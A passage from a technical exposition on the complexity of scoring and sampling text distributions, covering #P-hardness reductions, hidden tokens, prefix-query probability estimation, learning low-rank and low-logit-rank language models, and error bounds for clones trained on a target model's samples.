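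The proof uses formulas that are an "and" of clauses of the form (xᵢ or xⱼ), without any "not". Counting their satisfying assignments is #P-hard. For n variables, the circuit has a random input xᵢ for each variable and a random input zᵢⱼ for each pair of variables. For each pair it has two outputs:

- wᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ
- yᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ or xᵢ or xⱼ

To encode a formula, we choose an output string. We set wᵢⱼ to 0 if the clause (xᵢ or xⱼ) is in the formula and to 1 if it isn't, and we set every yᵢⱼ to 1. If wᵢⱼ is 1, then zᵢⱼ is 1 and yᵢⱼ is automatically 1. If wᵢⱼ is 0, then yᵢⱼ can be 1 only if xᵢ or xⱼ is 1, so the clause must hold. With ℓ = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the probability of this output string is

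(1/2^ℓ) × (number of satisfying assignments)/2ⁿ

Five of the eight assignments satisfy (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). The three variables form three pairs, so the string has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. The same circuit works for every formula in n variables, because the formula is encoded in the string whose probability we want.

Approximation is also hard. If we draw a graph with a vertex for each variable and an edge for each clause, an assignment satisfies the formula exactly when its false variables form an independent set, meaning that no two are neighbours. An approximate evaluator for this circuit would therefore also approximate the number of independent sets in any graph, which we saw earlier is intractable under standard assumptions.

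This is consistent with the reduction from counting to sampling. The circuit is a fast and perfect sampler, but the reduction also needs samples that begin with a chosen prefix. If we had them here, the telescoping product would work well. Suppose all the w outputs come first. Each w has a factor of 1/2, and each y that belongs to a clause has a factor of at least 3/4, since conditioning on earlier clauses of this kind can only make the next one more likely to hold. In the example, the y factors are 3/4 and 5/6, and their product is 5/8.

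The circuit only provides unrestricted draws. For 30 variables there are 435 pairs, so a draw matches the chosen w outputs with probability 2⁻⁴³⁵. We can still easily fix the w outputs by setting the z inputs directly. Fixing the y outputs is the difficult part, because we would need random assignments that satisfy all the clauses so far, which means sampling independent sets. Fixing part of the output does not leave a smaller OR circuit with free random inputs, so the family lacks the self-reducibility that the equivalence requires.

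### Writing the hidden steps out

A model can generate the text in these examples if it writes extra tokens first. The OR-gate model could first write the values of all the x and z inputs, each with probability 1/2, and then compute the outputs. A model of pseudorandom strings could start with the seed, and a model of factorizations could start with the primes. The method works for every efficient generator. If the generator uses r random bits, the model writes those bits first, and every later token has probability 0 or 1.

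The extended text is easy to sample and score, but scoring the visible part alone requires summing over the extra tokens, as with hidden reasoning. For the OR gates, this sum is the #P-hard quantity we started with. Extra tokens therefore let us generate any distribution that has an efficient generator, but we may lose the ability to score the visible text.

Lin and colleagues proved that the extra tokens add no expressive power if they all come after the visible text, because the visible text is then a prefix, and the model can already compute a prefix's probability. If the extra tokens come first, a model can give nonzero probability to exactly the members of any set in NP, such as all satisfiable formulas. It can write an assignment and then a formula which that assignment satisfies, which is far easier than finding an assignment for a given formula. The table follows their comparison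 of four kinds of model.

| Model | Polynomial size | Fast scoring | Fast drawing | Sets of strings it can permit exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes | some, but not all, that a fast program can recognise |
| Weights for whole strings | yes | yes, apart from Z | no | all that a fast program can recognise |
| Autoregressive with hidden tokens | yes | no | yes | all sets in NP |
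| Lookup table | no | yes | yes | any set |

Each entry describes what holds for every model of that kind, and particular models can do better. For example, scoring remains easy if the visible prefix determines the hidden tokens, because the sum then has only one term. But such tokens only give the model more time to compute, and the theorem of Lin and colleagues already allows any polynomial amount of time.

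### Which distributions allow both abilities

For a fixed order of the tokens, a distribution's next-token probabilities are efficient to compute exactly when its cumulative distribution function F(y) is. F(y) is the total probability of all strings up to and including y in alphabetical order. Arnon and colleagues credit this result to Fortnow.

Strings with the same prefix are consecutive in this order, so we can find the mass of a prefix by subtracting two values of F. For the eight equally likely strings without adjacent ones, the order is 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0101, 1000, 1001, 1010. The prefix 01 covers the fourth and fifth strings, so its mass is 5/8 − 3/8 = 2/8. Dividing by the mass of the prefix 0, which is 5/8, gives the chain-rule factor 2/5. We can also compute F from the masses by adding a string's own mass to the masses of the branches to the left of its path. For 0101, those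 branches are 00 and 0100, so F(0101) = 3/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 5/8.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses this description to build a language model from a compression program whose codes have the same alphabetical order as the texts. Given random bits, the decoder produces each text whose code has length L with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Because the decoder preserves order, the bit strings that decode to texts with a given prefix form one interval. Two binary searches find the ends of this interval, and its length is the probability that a text starts with that prefix.

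When all solutions to a self-reducible problem have equal weight, the mass of each prefix is proportional to the number of solutions that extend it. We can therefore compute next-token probabilities efficiently, exactly for spanning trees and to any chosen accuracy for perfect matchings in a bipartite graph. No comparable theorem covers human writing, because it has no short mathematical description from which we could derive the masses, and people do not always write things in the order they worked them out.

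## Estimating probabilities from a model that returns only samples

So far, we have scored text by reading the model's next-token probabilities. If a model returns only text, we have to estimate probabilities from how often outcomes occur in its samples. The number of samples we need depends on what we can fix in advance.

An *unrestricted draw* returns a complete text sampled from the target's distribution. With a *prefix query*, we choose a prefix and receive a random continuation. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) specifies that, given a prefix h, the target returns each continuation f with probability P(f given h), independently of its earlier answers. An unrestricted draw is a prefix query with an empty prefix.

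Each prefix is a smaller instance of the kind self-reducibility requires, and its solutions are the ways to finish the text. Prefix queries therefore provide everything needed for the telescoping product.

Many processes that are easy to run can't easily continue from a prefix we choose. For example, a program that prints the product of two primes and then its factors would have to factor a product we chose before it could continue. An autoregressive model can answer such prefix queries because it starts every step from a prefix anyway.

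### A text of twenty tokens

Take a text of 20 tokens, including the end token, in which each token has probability 1/2 given the ones before it. The whole text has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. We want to estimate this probability with a relative standard error ε of 10 per cent.

With unrestricted draws, we can only count how often the exact text appears. If its probability is P, the observed fraction in s draws has relative variance (1 − P)/(sP). For P ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, a relative variance of ε² = 0.01 requires about 105 million complete draws, and the text appears in about 100 of them.

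With prefix queries, we give the target model the tokens before each position in the text, repeatedly sample the next token, and record how often it matches the text. We then multiply the 20 frequencies. As when counting solutions, the relative variances nearly add up. With s draws per position, each frequency contributes 1/s, so the product has a relative variance of about 20/s. To reduce this to 0.01, we need 2,000 draws at each position, or 40,000 single-token draws in total.

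For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the number of draws at each position is

s = (1/ε²) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ

and the total is n times as large. Unrestricted draws cost about 1/(ε² × p₁p₂…pₙ). The cost with prefix queries thus depends on a sum over the positions, while the cost without them depends on a product, which grows exponentially with length. The table gives the number of requests for an error of 10 per cent when every token has probability 1/2. If the target returns probabilities, there is nothing to estimate.

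| What one request returns | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A complete text | 105 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| One random token after a chosen prefix | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| All next-token probabilities after a chosen prefix | 20 | 40 |

We know the whole text before we start, so we can score it in a single round by sending all 40,000 queries at once. Anari and colleagues showed that generating a text with prefix queries can take about n successive rounds.

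We can also request more than one token at a time. With blocks of two tokens, the text has ten blocks of probability 1/4, so (1 − p)/p is 3 for each. Each block needs 3,000 requests, for a total of 30,000. This is a quarter fewer than with single tokens, although the target generates 60,000 tokens instead of 40,000. Blocks of four need 37,500 requests, and the number rises quickly for longer blocks.

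Many comparisons need less accuracy than a relative error of 10 per cent, which is an error of about 0.1 in the natural logarithm of the probability. If an error of about 1 in the logarithm is acceptable, 20 draws per position are enough, or 400 in total. The text would almost certainly not appear in 400 unrestricted draws.

### One rare token

If one of the 20 tokens has probability 0.001 instead of 1/2, its term (1 − p)/p is 999, while each of the others is 1. The sum rises from 20 to 1,018, and the total number of draws rises from 40,000 to about 2 million.

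Most of these draws are wasted on the common tokens, which we can already estimate well. The cheapest plan makes the number of draws at each position proportional to the square root of (1 − p)/p, and its total is

(1/ε²) × ( Σ √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) )²

This comes to about 256,000 draws, including 160,000 for the rare token. We need rough estimates of the probabilities to use this plan, and a small first batch of draws can provide them for all but the rarest tokens.

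A counting algorithm avoids this problem by following the most probable branch at each step, as Drapeau and colleagues do, but to score a given text we have to follow the branches that the text takes. A single count also gives the probability of every solution. A model that returns only samples doesn't provide the relative weights of its texts, so we have to estimate the probability of each new text separately, though we can reuse the estimates for any prefix it shares with an earlier one.

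Texts written by the target itself also contain rare tokens, and we can calculate their effect on the average cost. At a given position, token v appears with probability p(v) and contributes (1 − p(v))/p(v). The average contribution is therefore

Σ p(v) × (1 − p(v))/p(v) = Σ (1 − p(v)) = V − 1

where V is the number of possible tokens, all with positive probability. For two symbols the average is 1, so scoring a string drawn from the target takes n²/ε² draws on average, the same growth as for counting. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the average is about 100,000. Most texts cost far less than this, but a token that appears once in a billion draws costs about a billion times as much as a common one.

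If a token never appears in s draws, its estimated probability is zero, but we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/s. More draws won't help if truncation has removed the token, because it will never appear, whatever probability the network gave it.

Kakade and colleagues meet the same obstacle. They can estimate the probability of a continuation to within a factor of 1 ± ζ if every step has probability at least on the order of ζ/T, where T is the length of the texts, but a single rarer step makes this hard. Their algorithm needs only certain sums over many continuations. Continuations with such a rare step contribute little to these sums, so they add a test that detects them and leaves them out.

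In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) replace the target with a distribution close to it in total variation. The first time their algorithm reaches a prefix, it estimates the next-character probabilities from repeated queries, raises very small values to a fixed minimum, and stores the result. It reuses the stored values whenever that prefix comes up again, so all its answers are exact for this single distribution.

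A rare text can still get a very wrong probability, which is the tradeoff for using a number of samples that does not depend on the rarest token. With an alphabet of ten characters and a tolerance of 0.01 per step, the minimum estimate is 10⁻⁶, so a character with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ gets an estimate at least a thousand times too high.

### What the interface has to accept

Many language model interfaces accept any sequence and return the logits for the next token, according to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025). Such an interface lets us score a text directly.

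If an interface returns only text, the caller can query a prefix directly only if the interface lets them write the start of the answer. Otherwise, each request returns an unrestricted draw of the answer. A message that asks the model to continue a sentence is a new prompt, and the reply has its own distribution, so the message is not a prefix query for that sentence.

Hidden reasoning can bias this estimate. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each with probability 0.9 after half of the possible chains of reasoning and 0.1 after the other half. The answer's total probability is ½ × (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41. If the model draws a fresh chain for every query, regardless of the prefix we supply, the measured frequency of each token is near 0.5, and the product is about 0.25. The correct second factor is 0.82, because an answer that began with the first token probably followed a chain that favours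 both tokens. The estimate is valid only if the model draws its hidden chain conditional on the visible prefix, or if the prefix includes the chain.

### A secret that prefix queries reveal

We can also use prefix queries to learn whole distributions, including some that are apparently too hard to learn from unrestricted draws. The standard example is *parity with noise*. The target generates 100 fair bits and then one more bit, which is 1 if a secret subset of the 100 positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The target then flips this last bit with probability 0.1.

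Without the flips, we could find the subset from a little over 100 draws using linear algebra. Researchers widely believe that the flips prevent any efficient algorithm from finding it from unrestricted draws. The 100 bits practically never repeat, so we can't average the noise away.

Prefix queries let us find the secret subset. We supply a 100-bit prefix with a single 1 at position i and sample the last bit. It is 1 with probability 0.9 if position i belongs to the subset, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The majority of 21 samples is wrong about once in 700,000 cases, so with 21 queries for each position, or 2,100 in total, we find the whole subset with a probability above 99.9 per cent.

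This trick is specific to parities. Kakade and colleagues asked whether prefix queries help with hidden Markov models in general. Such a model has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the current state sets the probabilities of the next symbol and of the next state, and an observer sees only the symbols. Parity with noise on texts of length T is a hidden Markov model with 4T states, so learning hidden Markov models from unrestricted draws is at least as hard as learning parity with noise.

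Their results depend on the *rank* of the distribution. For each prefix length, the probabilities P(f given h) form a table with a column for every prefix h of that length and a row for every continuation f. The distribution has rank r if, at every length, all the other columns can be written as weighted sums of some r columns. A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S, because a prefix affects the future only through the probabilities of the S states.

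Kakade and colleagues first assume that the target returns the exact probability of any continuation after any prefix. Their algorithm keeps a few prefixes and test continuations at each length, builds a model from them, and compares the model's predictions with the target's probabilities on random texts. A wrong prediction identifies a prefix that the current ones do not cover, and the algorithm adds it. For binary strings, the running time is polynomial in r, the string length and 1/ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the model and the target.

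When the target returns only random continuations, the theorem also assumes high *fidelity*. Fidelity is low when the distribution of continuations after some prefix is almost, but not exactly, a weighted sum of the distributions after other prefixes. Sampling noise then makes the difference hard to detect. The number of queries is also polynomial in 1/fidelity. Parity with noise has high fidelity, but some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity.

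Liu and Moitra removed this assumption. For any distribution of rank r, their method needs a number of queries polynomial in r, the alphabet size, the length and 1/ε. The main difficulty was controlling errors. After each character, the copy has to express the new prefix as a weighted sum of the stored prefixes of the next length, and small errors in the weights can multiply from step to step. Replacing the result with the nearest distribution that has moderate weights may double the total variation distance to the true distribution at each step, which could increase it by a factor of about a million over 20 steps.

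The algorithm therefore chooses the nearest distribution in KL divergence. If K is a convex set of distributions and z* is the member with the smallest KL(z ‖ w), then replacing w by z* does not increase the divergence from any member of K. The true distribution is nearly a member of the set used here, so the correction can barely increase the divergence from it, even though the true distribution is unknown. The errors of successive steps then add up instead of multiplying. Once the copy is complete, we can draw from it without any further queries.

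### Low rank in the logits

Large language models do not have low rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty point out that if we sample n prefixes from such a model, the continuations of different prefixes hardly overlap. None of the n columns is then a weighted sum of the others, however large n is.

They found more structure in the logits. The *logit matrix* has a row for each prefix h and a column for each pair of a text f and a next token z. Each entry is the log-probability of z after h followed by f, minus the average log-probability of all tokens at that point. The model has *logit rank* d if this matrix never has rank above d, whichever prefixes and texts we choose for its rows and columns.

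A model that writes ten random bits and then repeats them almost without error has a much higher rank than logit rank. Each of its 1,024 ten-bit prefixes leads to a different continuation, so its rank is 1,024. But the logit of each repeated bit depends only on the bit it copies, so ten numbers determine a whole row and the logit rank is at most 11.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured how closely real models fit this description. They took up to 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 further texts from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each further text. The models came from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families and had 1 to 7 billion weights.

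A matrix is a sum of independent components whose sizes are its singular values, and it has a good low-rank approximation when all but a few of these values are small. In these matrices the i-th singular value shrank roughly as i^(−α). If α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative accuracy however large the matrix is, but if α is below 1/2, the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix. The threshold is 1/2 because the sum of the squares i^(−2α) is finite only for a larger α. Most trained models had an α slightly above 1/2, such as 0.536 for the OLMo model with 7 billion weights, while an untrained OLMo model had 0.374. Within each trained model, α was nearly the same for smaller parts of the matrix, which suggests that it would also stay nearly the same for much larger matrices.

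However, 0.536 is only just above the threshold, so the bound on the relative error at rank r shrinks as r^(−0.036), and halving the bound takes more than 200 million times the rank. In their later work, Golowich and colleagues measured the average error in single logits for an OLMo model with about a billion weights. The error fell as d^(−0.1), where d is the rank, so raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes about 37 per cent of the error, and halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank.

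They also proved theorems about learning such models. Unrestricted draws are not enough even when the logit rank is low, since a model of logit rank 2 can contain parity with noise. The table compares the results for prefix queries. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the rank, the length, the vocabulary size and 1/ε.

| Result | Answer to a query | Targets | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and colleagues | exact probability of a continuation | any rank r, two symbols | polynomial |
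| Kakade and colleagues | random continuation | rank r with high fidelity | polynomial, also in 1/fidelity |
| Liu and Moitra | random continuation | any rank r | polynomial |
| Golowich and colleagues, October 2025 | all next-token logits | logit rank exactly d | polynomial |
| Golowich and colleagues, December 2025 | all next-token logits | logit rank approximately d | polynomial, but the approximation limits the accuracy |

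The last two results require logits because differences between the probabilities of rare tokens are hard to detect from samples. Suppose two tokens have logits 40 and 0 after one prefix, and 40 and 20 after another. The second token has probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the first prefix and 2 × 10⁻⁹ after the second, so a million draws from each would almost certainly look the same. But an algorithm that forms weighted sums of logits may multiply both pairs by 1/40. The logits then become 1 and 0 after the first prefix, and 1 and 0.5 after the second, which gives the second token probabilities of 0.27 and 0.38 respectively.

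The December algorithm stores a set of prefixes for each length and a set of test texts, and writes the row of any new prefix as a weighted sum of stored rows. It checks each sum on fresh continuations from the target. When a check fails, the algorithm adds the failing continuation to the test texts, which happens only about d times per length, up to logarithmic factors. To stop the weights from growing, it recomputes those for all earlier positions together at each step and keeps them below a fixed bound. The finished copy computes an explicit probability for every next token, so it can score texts as well as generate them.

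The theorem does not yet cover the measured models. It requires the average logit error at rank d to be at most 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C, but the measured exponent is about 0.1. The error must also be much smaller than the inverse of a polynomial in the vocabulary size. Even if that polynomial were the vocabulary size itself, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require an average error below 0.00001.

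The algorithm may still be useful where the theorem does not apply. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000. The stories they print from the copy are readable, with errors such as "One day was a little girl".

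## What training on samples gives the clone

The usual way to copy a language model is simpler than the algorithms for low-rank targets. We collect texts from the target and train an autoregressive network to predict each token from the ones before it. The clone can then score any text, even if the target never returned any probabilities.

### Where the evaluator comes from

Even an untrained autoregressive network can score text, so the clone has an evaluator because it is autoregressive. This is true whether the target is another language model, a closed chatbot, a group of people or a program that prints random primes.

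Sometimes a clone makes it easier to estimate probabilities than the target does. If a target writes a hidden chain of reasoning before each answer, the probability of an answer is a sum over all possible chains. A clone trained on questions and visible answers learns to predict the answer directly, so it estimates this sum in one pass. The estimate can't be good for every target, because some distributions have next-token probabilities that can't be computed efficiently. For those targets, the clone still returns a number, with no indication that it is wrong.

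The clone imitates whatever process produced its training texts, including the sampling settings. If the target's software removed unlikely tokens, the clone learns the truncated distribution, and its scores estimate the probabilities after truncation.

### One divergence, two errors

Let P be the target's distribution and Q the clone's. Training lowers the log-loss, which for a text y is the sum of −ln Q(token given prefix) over its tokens. By the chain rule, this sum is −ln Q(y). Averaged over texts from the target, it splits into two parts:

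average of −ln Q(y) = average of −ln P(y) + average of ln( P(y)/Q(y) )

The first term on the right is the entropy of the target, which does not depend on the clone. The second is KL(P ‖ Q), the divergence from target to clone. Lowering the average log-loss therefore lowers this divergence by the same amount. Cao and Vempala state this identity using the loss per token multiplied by the length of the text.

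For the small formula with the three solutions 00, 10 and 11, the target is uniform, with entropy ln 3, or 1.0986 nats. The lopsided sampler, which gives 00 probability 0.30 and the others 0.35 each, has an average log-loss of 1.1012 nats. The difference of 0.0026 nats matches the divergence we found earlier.

The chain rule also splits KL(P ‖ Q) into a sum with one term per position. Each term is the KL divergence between the target's and the clone's next-token probabilities after the same prefix, averaged over prefixes from the target. In the small example, the target and clone agree on the second symbol, so the whole 0.0026 comes from the first, where the clone gives 0 a probability of 0.30 instead of 1/3.

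Nobody knows the entropy of human writing, so the loss alone doesn't show how far a clone is from its target. A loss of 2 nats per token could mean a nearly perfect copy of unpredictable text or a poor copy of predictable text. We can still compare two clones, because the entropy cancels when we subtract their losses. If the target returns probabilities, we can also estimate the divergence directly by averaging ln P(y) − ln Q(y) over fresh texts from the target.

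This one number limits the errors of both the clone's abilities. For generation, the total variation distance between P and Q is at most √(KL/2), as before. For scoring, the average absolute error in the log-probability, over texts from the target, satisfies

average |ln P(y) − ln Q(y)| ≤ KL + √(2·KL)

To prove this, let r = ln(P(y)/Q(y)). The average of r over texts drawn from the target is the KL divergence, but positive and negative errors cancel in it. We therefore write |r| = r + 2 max(−r, 0), where the last term is positive only for texts whose probability the clone overestimates. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, max(−r, 0) is at most max(Q(y)/P(y) − 1, 0). The average of this bound over the target is at most the sum of max(Q(y) − P(y), 0) over all texts, which is the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(KL/2), so the average of |r| is at most KL + 2√(KL/2)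 = KL + √(2·KL).

For the lopsided sampler, the average error is 0.068 and the bound is 0.075. For texts of 1,000 tokens, the bounds are as follows.

| Divergence per token | Divergence per text | Total variation distance, at most | Average error in log-probability, at most | The same error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 1 nat | 0.71 | 2.41 | 11 |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.1 nats | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.7 |

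Suppose someone receives one text, from the target or the clone with equal probability, and has to guess which produced it. With unlimited computing power, the best guess is right with probability ½(1 + TV), which is at most 85 per cent in the first row and 61 per cent in the second. At 0.002 nats per token, the first bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative. Because of the square root, dividing the divergence by ten divides the bound on the distance by only about three.

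### Average accuracy and the single text

Both bounds are averages over the target's own texts, and a rare text hardly counts in such an average. Suppose that a text has probability 10⁻⁹ under the target and 10⁻¹⁸ under the clone. The clone's score is wrong by a factor of a billion, yet the text adds only

10⁻⁹ × ln(10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats

to the divergence. Texts that the target never produces add nothing at all. The divergence does limit their total probability under the clone, to at most 1 − exp(−KL), but the clone may put all of it on one string. With a divergence of 0.1 nats, a single piece of nonsense could have probability 0.095.

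An approximate counter gives a much stronger guarantee than the clone does. When the distribution is uniform on a solution set, the counter lets us compute the probability of any string we choose to within a factor of 1 + ε, with high probability. The clone's guarantee holds for texts sampled from the target, and it can fail completely for a text we choose.

The clone rarely overestimates the probability of a text from the target by a large factor. The texts it overestimates by a factor of 100 or more have a total probability of at most 1 under the clone, so the target produces one of them at most 1 per cent of the time. This holds for every clone, even an untrained one. Underestimation has no comparable limit unless the divergence is bounded.

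Training texts are draws from the target distribution, so they provide little information about rare events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n draws are too few to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ if both are far below 1/n.

A rare text may consist of common steps. Thirty tokens with probability 1/2 each give a text a probability of about 10⁻⁹. If similar prefixes occur throughout the training texts, the clone can learn every one of these steps and score the text accurately, even if nobody has written it. If a text is instead rare because one token has probability 10⁻⁹, the training texts almost certainly contain no example of that step, and the score depends on how the network generalises.

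### Clones of a known model

To measure a clone's errors on individual texts, we need a target whose probabilities we know. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used a language model as the target. They trained a network with the GPT2-medium design on 1.5 million sentences from the web and sampled from it at temperature 0.85. They then trained clones on a million of its texts, using transformers of several sizes and an LSTM (a recurrent network), and scored 500,000 further texts with both the target and the clones.

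The clones gave most of the test texts too low a probability. They had to underestimate log-probability on average, because the mean of ln Q(y) − ln P(y) over the target's texts is minus the KL divergence, and so is never positive. The underestimation was worse for less probable texts, and the clones did not make up for it by overestimating the most probable ones.

To find the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test text, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This produced 15 million strings. The clone's scores were about right after a few edits but too high after more. It also overestimated the probability of strings of randomly chosen tokens. So the clone had moved probability from the target's rare but well-formed texts to strings that the target would hardly ever generate.

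After about five training passes over the same million texts, GPT2-medium's scores for those texts nearly matched the target's, for rare and common texts alike, but the error on new texts remained. In another test, the networks trained on 500,000 new texts in each of 60 rounds, or 30 million in total. The error on test texts fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

The table gives perplexities on new texts from the target. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and LeBrun and colleagues averaged it over sentences.

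| Clone | 1 million training texts | 30 million training texts |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT2-small | 26.7 | – |
| GPT2-medium | 25.4 | 21.6 |
| GPT2-large | – | 21.3 |

We can use the table to estimate a minimum for the divergence. All the clones have the same target, so its entropy cancels when we compare their losses. The best clone's divergence can't be negative. GPT2-medium trained on a million texts has a loss about ln(25.4/21.3), or 0.18 nats per token, higher than the best clone's, so its divergence is at least about that large. (This is rough, because an average of perplexities is not quite the exponential of an average loss.) For a 20-token sentence the minimum is about 3.5 nats, which makes the bound on the total variation distance useless.

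The GPT2-medium clone has the same design as the target, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the target exactly. Its remaining error therefore comes from limited data and imperfect training. The networks and training sets were small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error would remain at a much larger scale. Across four target temperatures from 0.70 to 1.15, clones of the more predictable targets had larger errors.

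The training algorithm can contribute to the error. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) tested small networks on an artificial language of 2,048 tokens in which each token depends only on the one before. Adam, a standard training algorithm, divides each update to a weight by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. A setting called β₂ determines how many steps this average effectively spans, which is about 20 when β₂ = 0.95.

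The test counted a token as rare if it was expected to appear less than once in 20 batches of training data. With β₂ = 0.95, Adam gave such tokens too little probability, with a mean log-ratio of −2.72, a factor of about 15. The related algorithms RMSProp and AdamW had mean log-ratios of −2.65 and −2.25. A plausible explanation is that a rare token's effect on the running average controlled by β₂ fades between its appearances, so the many small updates that lower the token's probability have too much effect compared with the occasional large update that raises it. With β₂ = 0.999, the average covers about 1,000 steps, and the predicted bias was only −0.03, too small for the experiment to detect.

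### Longer texts

If the divergence per token is fixed, the divergence for the whole text grows in proportion to its length. But a longer training text also contains more information, which can reduce the divergence per token.

Suppose a target writes a or b at each position, and the probability of a is unknown but the same at every position. A clone that estimates this probability from N training tokens has an expected divergence of about 1/(2N) nats per token. With 5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, N is 5 million, so the divergence is 10⁻⁷ nats per token and 10⁻⁴ per text. If the 5,000 texts are ten times as long, the divergence per token is ten times smaller, and the divergence per text is still 10⁻⁴. If the clone instead estimates a separate probability for each position, each estimate uses only 5,000 tokens, and the divergence per text is 0.1 nats for texts of 1,000 tokens and 1 nat for texts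 of 10,000.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose that the target is one of M candidate models and that we choose the candidate with the lowest log-loss on n training texts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ ( √P(y) − √Q(y) )² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, and its square root is an upper bound on the total variation distance. The length of the texts doesn't appear on the right-hand side. With a million candidates, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0037 and the total variation distance at most 0.061.

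The theorem uses Hellinger distance because log-loss has no upper limit. A candidate might give almost no probability to a rare text missing from the training set, which could make the KL divergence enormous. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the average error in log-probability, but it does bound the error for most texts. If Q(y) is at most a quarter of P(y), then √P(y) − √Q(y) is at least half of √P(y), so the text contributes at least P(y)/4 to the sum. In the example, the target produces such texts at most 4 × 0.0037 of the time, or about 1.5 per cent.

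For large networks, the theorem's bound is weak. A billion weights of 16 bits each allow 2^(16 billion) candidates, whose natural logarithm is about 11 billion, so we would need about 2 trillion texts to bring the bound on the squared distance below 0.01. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error depends on text length. When all positions share the same weights, as in a transformer, the bound doesn't grow with length, because longer texts don't require more candidates.

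The result removes an extra factor of the length that older analyses contained. Those analyses included it because a clone's early mistake leads to a prefix that the training texts never covered, where further mistakes are likely. Foster and colleagues compare whole texts instead, so a text that has gone wrong counts as one error however many more mistakes follow. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clones worse. The results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

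### If the target is outside the clone's reach

The theorem assumes that one of the candidates is the target. This is usually false when the clone has fewer weights than its target, and length can then matter a great deal.

Suppose that in 99 per cent of texts the target picks a or b with equal probability at each position, and in the other 1 per cent it writes only a's. The clone has no memory, so it can learn only one probability for a. If that probability were 0.5, the clone's distance from the target would be about 0.01 for texts of any substantial length. But training on log-loss sets it to 0.505, the overall share of a's. This hardly matters for texts of 100 letters. For texts of 10,000 letters, the clone writes 50 extra a's on average, which is one standard deviation of the count, and its distance from the target is about 0.39. For a million letters, the distance is nearly 1.

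This happens because log-loss gives weight to texts the clone can't model. A text of 10,000 a's has a log-loss of 6,931 nats under the fair-coin clone. Raising the probability of a to 0.505 lowers the average loss over all texts by half a nat, but it makes the clone worse at imitating the 99 per cent of texts it could have imitated perfectly.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compared the trained clone's squared Hellinger distance from the target with that of the best available candidate. With ordinary log-loss training on texts of length H, the clone's squared distance can be larger by a factor of order H, and in the worst case the ratio is unbounded. A modified loss reduces the ratio to about H, up to logarithmic factors. No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do substantially better.

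The training texts contain enough information to keep the ratio constant. A known statistical method does so by comparing candidates with each other on whole texts, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also studied models that compute logits as weighted sums of fixed features. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for these models can keep the ratio constant, or even hold it to certain functions that grow more slowly than every positive power of H. With only two possible tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of about H/K for any constant K, though its running time increases steeply with K. The ratio's dependence on length is therefore partly due to limited computation.

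### Tests that see only a short passage

A reader rarely examines a text of 1,000 tokens as a whole. Cao and Vempala consider tests that look at k consecutive tokens and the prefix before them. We take a prefix from a target text, let either the target or the clone continue it, and see how often the test answers yes. The test's advantage is the difference between the two frequencies, averaged over all positions. For texts of n tokens it is at most

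√( k × KL / (2n) )

If the divergence is 1 nat per 1,000 tokens, a test on ten tokens has an advantage of at most 0.07, compared with at most 0.71 for a test on all 1,000.

The main theorem of Cao and Vempala explains why training reduces such advantages without anyone specifying the tests. If a test has advantage α, lowering the clone's probability of the continuations that the test marks as suspicious reduces the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. So if even a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by that much, no test of the given size has advantage α. For k = 10 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token.

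With two possible tokens, the loss starts at no more than ln 2 per token and can't fall below zero, so it can drop by 0.00025 fewer than 2,800 times. A recurrent network of moderate size, independent of the length of the texts, is therefore enough to pass all the tests. But this network can take time exponential in k to run, and the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. The theorem also doesn't cover how many texts training needs. Since every prefix comes from the target, the guarantee doesn't apply to a clone that continues its own earlier mistakes.

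### Targets that defeat every efficient learner

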